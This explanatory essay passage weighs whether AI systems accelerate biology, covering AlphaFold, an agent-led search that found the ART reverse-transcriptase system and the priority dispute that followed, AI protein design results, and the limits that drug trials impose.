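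The people who adopted AlphaFold early may have been more productive to begin with. Even if the study's estimate is right, the supply of structures rose more than a thousandfold while the output of the people using them rose by about half, a gap much like those in Jones's model of bottlenecks. Biologists can't learn from a predicted shape alone what the protein does in a living cell, or whether blocking it would help a patient. OpenAI says that by mid-2025 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had passed phase 3, the large final trials. Drugs take so long to develop that this is weak evidence about AlphaFold's eventual value, but it does show how slowly a breakthrough in one step reaches patients.

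AlphaFold made other searches possible almost at once. Cas13, a relative of Cas9, cuts RNA instead of DNA. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Cas13 proteins have similar shapes, but their sequences differ so much that knowing one hardly helps in finding another. Peter Yoon, a researcher there, used AlphaFold's structures to find Cas13 enzymes that sequence searches had missed.

### A search through virus DNA

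Yoon then joined Anthropic and became the first author of its September 2026 report on a CRISPR-like system, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Sequence databases double in size about every four years, and Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues thought a language model might help search them. Ordinary programs can sort sequences only by features that somebody has specified in advance, so they miss anything odd that nobody thought to look for. An expert would notice the oddity but can't read billions of sequences.

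The team chose to look for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that bacteria often use against viruses. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Agents running Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, received a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

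An agent made the main find while following a side path. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a jumbo phage, an exceptionally large virus that infects bacteria, and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing up the pattern, the agent counted the repeats and checked whether known systems or published papers contained anything similar.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA sequence about 200 letters long. The row resembles CRISPR repeats, but ART has none of the *cas* genes. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems combine these features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is the main reason to think ART might become a tool.

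People did more than the phrase "Claude-led discovery" suggests. They picked the enzyme family and the database, read the 19 reports and decided what to pursue. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the study's authors also directed the later analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code, and human scientists did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Two of them, Matthew Durrant and Nicholas Perry, had already led the work describing bridge RNAs, another natural system for rearranging DNA. Their judgment about where to look may have contributed as much to the discovery as the search did.

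Experiments showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and in mid-October nobody knew what ART does. Research on ART is a little further along than research on CRISPR was when Ishino found its repeats in 1986, but nobody has yet explained ART as Mojica explained CRISPR in 2003. Biologists now have much better tools, so the remaining steps may take far less than the decade that CRISPR needed after Mojica's explanation.

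### Who noticed it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, soon said that his team already knew about the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), republished from The New York Times, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Rodríguez Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and he and his colleagues nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had not published any of this work, but he said they had known about the repeats for more than a year.

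Mestre worried that Anthropic might have used the team's material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. CNN covered the dispute in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Mestre telling CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company implied.

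If Anthropic is right about the training data, this looks like a multiple discovery. The transcripts that Yoon and colleagues describe show an agent reading the DNA and remarking on the repeats, which is evidence that the crucial step was independent. They can't show how much the researchers who wrote the brief already knew. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Comparing the Copenhagen team's dated drafts with Anthropic's transcripts could establish who noticed what and when.

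As with human rivals, the gain to biology depends on how much later the other team would have published. Even three years would be short compared with the decades in Amodei's account of CRISPR.

The speed of the search is better evidence for Amodei's view than what it found. CRISPR research in the 1990s lacked people willing to spend their time on unexplained repeats, and Anthropic could now repeat its one-day search for hundreds of other enzyme families that nobody is studying. But the search only covered data that other people had already collected, and its results still need laboratory work. If Anthropic ran one such search a week, each search yielded 19 reports, and each report took one biologist a year to investigate, the company would need nearly a thousand biologists to keep up. Ranking the reports better would reduce that number, but how much depends on how many of the 19 are real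 and interesting.

### Designing proteins

A second Anthropic project comes closer to measuring returns to intelligence directly. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, called the target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes using Claude to design small proteins that attach to such targets. Specialists have typically needed weeks or months of computing and screening for each target. People gave Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), public design programs and a time limit. After that, they only approved requests for access and kept the computers running. Claude chose where on each target the designed proteins should attach, ran the programs and picked 30 designs per target.

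Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs, a step that takes weeks. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. Anthropic puts the usual success rate in the field at 10 to 15%. The table shows results for the three main runs, with design and success counts calculated from the published rates.

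| Model and method | Maximum computing per target (processor-hours) | Designs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 960 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 960 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 2,500 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |

The first two rows compare a weaker and a stronger model with the same programs, time and computing. The stronger model had 18% more successes, which could be due to chance. It also failed completely on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the weaker model succeeded where several expert groups had failed. Working on one target at a time, with up to 2.6 times as much computing for each, helped more than using the stronger model. The two models are much closer in ability to each other than to the system Amodei envisions, so the comparison can't rule out large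 returns from a larger increase in ability.

Both models beat the field's usual success rate. Against one target, RBX1, Mythos Preview's success rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for people in a design competition. It is hard to say how much of that was skill, because Claude also had far more computing power than many entrants could afford. The designs were new, but attaching to a target is only the first step toward a drug. Adaptyv Bio judges Claude at least expert-level at running protein design tools, but answers "no, not yet" to its own question of whether AI can now solve all diseases.

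### Hypotheses and protocols

Other AI systems have used laboratory results to plan further experiments. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to automated equipment that makes proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients and reaction conditions, the equipment tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round. OpenAI reports that the system tested more than 36,000 conditions in six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. A person testing 100 conditions a day would need about a year to test that many.

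That is a useful improvement to a known method. However, statistical programs already beat experts in a similar chemistry game. Comparing GPT-5's results with those of such a program using the same machines would show how much GPT-5's knowledge of biology added.

*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* describes a smaller loop that needs little more than a starting protein sequence and a way to measure success. Models suggest changes to the enzyme, and robots make and test the variants. In four weeks, with fewer than 500 variants, the platform made one enzyme 26 times as active at neutral pH. People chose the enzyme and the property to improve, as in the Ginkgo project.

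AI systems have also proposed medical ideas. Oral Alpan, an immunologist, had a patient with severe eczema who had reacted to even traces of wheat for twenty years. After starting dupilumab, an eczema drug, the patient ate wheat by accident and had no reaction. The symptoms returned when the patient stopped the drug and cleared when the patient resumed it. Alpan's group later found seven more patients with similar responses. A colleague gave GPT-5 Pro an anonymous version of the case before these results were published, and it ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments.

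This is a fair test in one respect, because the model couldn't have read the answer. But dupilumab already treated other allergic diseases, so a well-read immunologist might have suggested it too. The doctors had also made the discovery before GPT-5 Pro saw the case. Alpan is now using ChatGPT to help plan blood tests of other existing drugs.

In another case, the lead came from the AI system. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, used its AutoDiscovery program to generate and test hypotheses on The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the world's most studied collections of cancer data. The program found an unexpected signal that researchers at Providence, an American hospital group, later confirmed. This suggests that even heavily studied datasets contain findings that people have missed.

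### Data and robots or better ideas

Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, interprets recent progress very differently from Amodei. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that AI had advanced mainly when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and let more powerful computers learn. Albergotti thinks the same is becoming true of biology. He expects the next drugs to come from brute-force analysis of huge datasets, and later discoveries from robots that run trial-and-error experiments around the clock. In that case, biology would gain more from measurements and machines than from clever hypotheses, whether from people or AI systems.

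The column names no particular drugs, but some laboratory results fit its argument well. The best example may be *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which reports the first working virus genomes designed by AI. The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers used them to design new versions of ΦX174, a small virus that infects *E. coli*, then made and tested about 300 of the designs. Sixteen produced working viruses, and the researchers did not need a theory of why those designs worked. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* contrasts this with a 2012 project in which biologists rearranged the same genome by careful reasoning, and argues that people could not have designed some of the new genomes rationally.

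Better tools can also matter more than a better model. Anthropic describes a test in which several AI agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers gave the agents an ordinary program that fetches the records in a fixed way.

AlphaFold doesn't fit Albergotti's account as neatly, because all the competing teams had the structures but only one used them so well. In other cases, biologists have plenty of data but too little time to think about it. Iain Cheeseman, a cell biologist, can recall the functions of about 5,000 genes, yet interpreting the results of switching genes off takes him hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic, his student Matteo Di Bernardo built a Claude-based system that follows Cheeseman's approach, including which sources he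 checks and what he finds interesting. Expert attention was the scarce input here, though the system also needed an expert to imitate.

Data and intelligence probably each make the other more valuable. More robots would have helped Ishino very little in 1986, and even a cleverer Mojica could not have matched spacers to viruses nobody had sequenced. Albergotti's view may be most accurate for problems where the goal is already clear and a machine can test thousands of candidates cheaply. It is less convincing for choosing the goal, which people still did in most of these projects. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expects agents to matter more in the unglamorous work between discoveries than in producing another AlphaFold.

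### OpenAI's case for faster cures

OpenAI bases its case largely on that kind of work. Like Jones, it blames the burden of knowledge for slowing research, and it expects AI to translate between specialties. It says about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, three-quarters of them to find and compare papers. OpenAI sells the product it recommends, and its usage figures don't measure how many discoveries resulted.

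It also lists examples of faster early development. In one, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, chose a target for a lung disease and had a candidate ready for safety testing within 18 months. But OpenAI's figures suggest limited savings overall. The full path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years, of which clinical trials take a median of 8.3. If AI made everything before the trials instantaneous, a typical 13.5-year path would be about 1.6 times as fast. The report also cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%. Adding a 20% cut would make the whole path about twice as fast.

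Fewer than 8% of drugs that enter trials reach approval, so raising the success rate could achieve more than increasing speed. OpenAI concedes that gains from AI will stall without more capacity for testing and manufacturing, and it asks governments to pay for laboratories and trial networks as well as access to AI. Its position on this point is close to Albergotti's.

### A breakthrough on the scale of gene editing

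Within a few years of the first papers, CRISPR gave thousands of laboratories a cheap way to edit genes in many species, which had been slow or impossible. A comparable AI result would have to spread as widely. To support Amodei's forecast, the AI system would also need to have supplied the hard step when no human team was about to do so.

AlphaFold meets the first requirement. More than 20,000 papers cite it, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But people had the idea and built the system, so like sequencing and optogenetics, it is a breakthrough tool that a talented group invented. Its success doesn't show that AI can make many breakthroughs itself.

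Most of the newer results improve on existing tools. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team used an AI platform to design a TnpB, a very small RNA-guided enzyme that cuts DNA. Biologists think natural TnpBs are the ancestors of CRISPR's cutting enzymes. OpenAI also cites a 2025 paper in which gene editors designed with language models outperformed natural ones. Smaller and better editors could matter a great deal to patients, but biologists already knew how to edit genes.

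These enzymes, the designed viruses and binding proteins, and ART are not yet breakthroughs on that scale, though ART might become one. Researchers would first have to show that its enzyme writes DNA and that the short RNAs direct it. They would then have to change those RNAs to target something new, and get the system working in human cells. The comparable experiments for CRISPR took about six years after the Danisco team showed what the system was for, and several laboratories were racing to do them.
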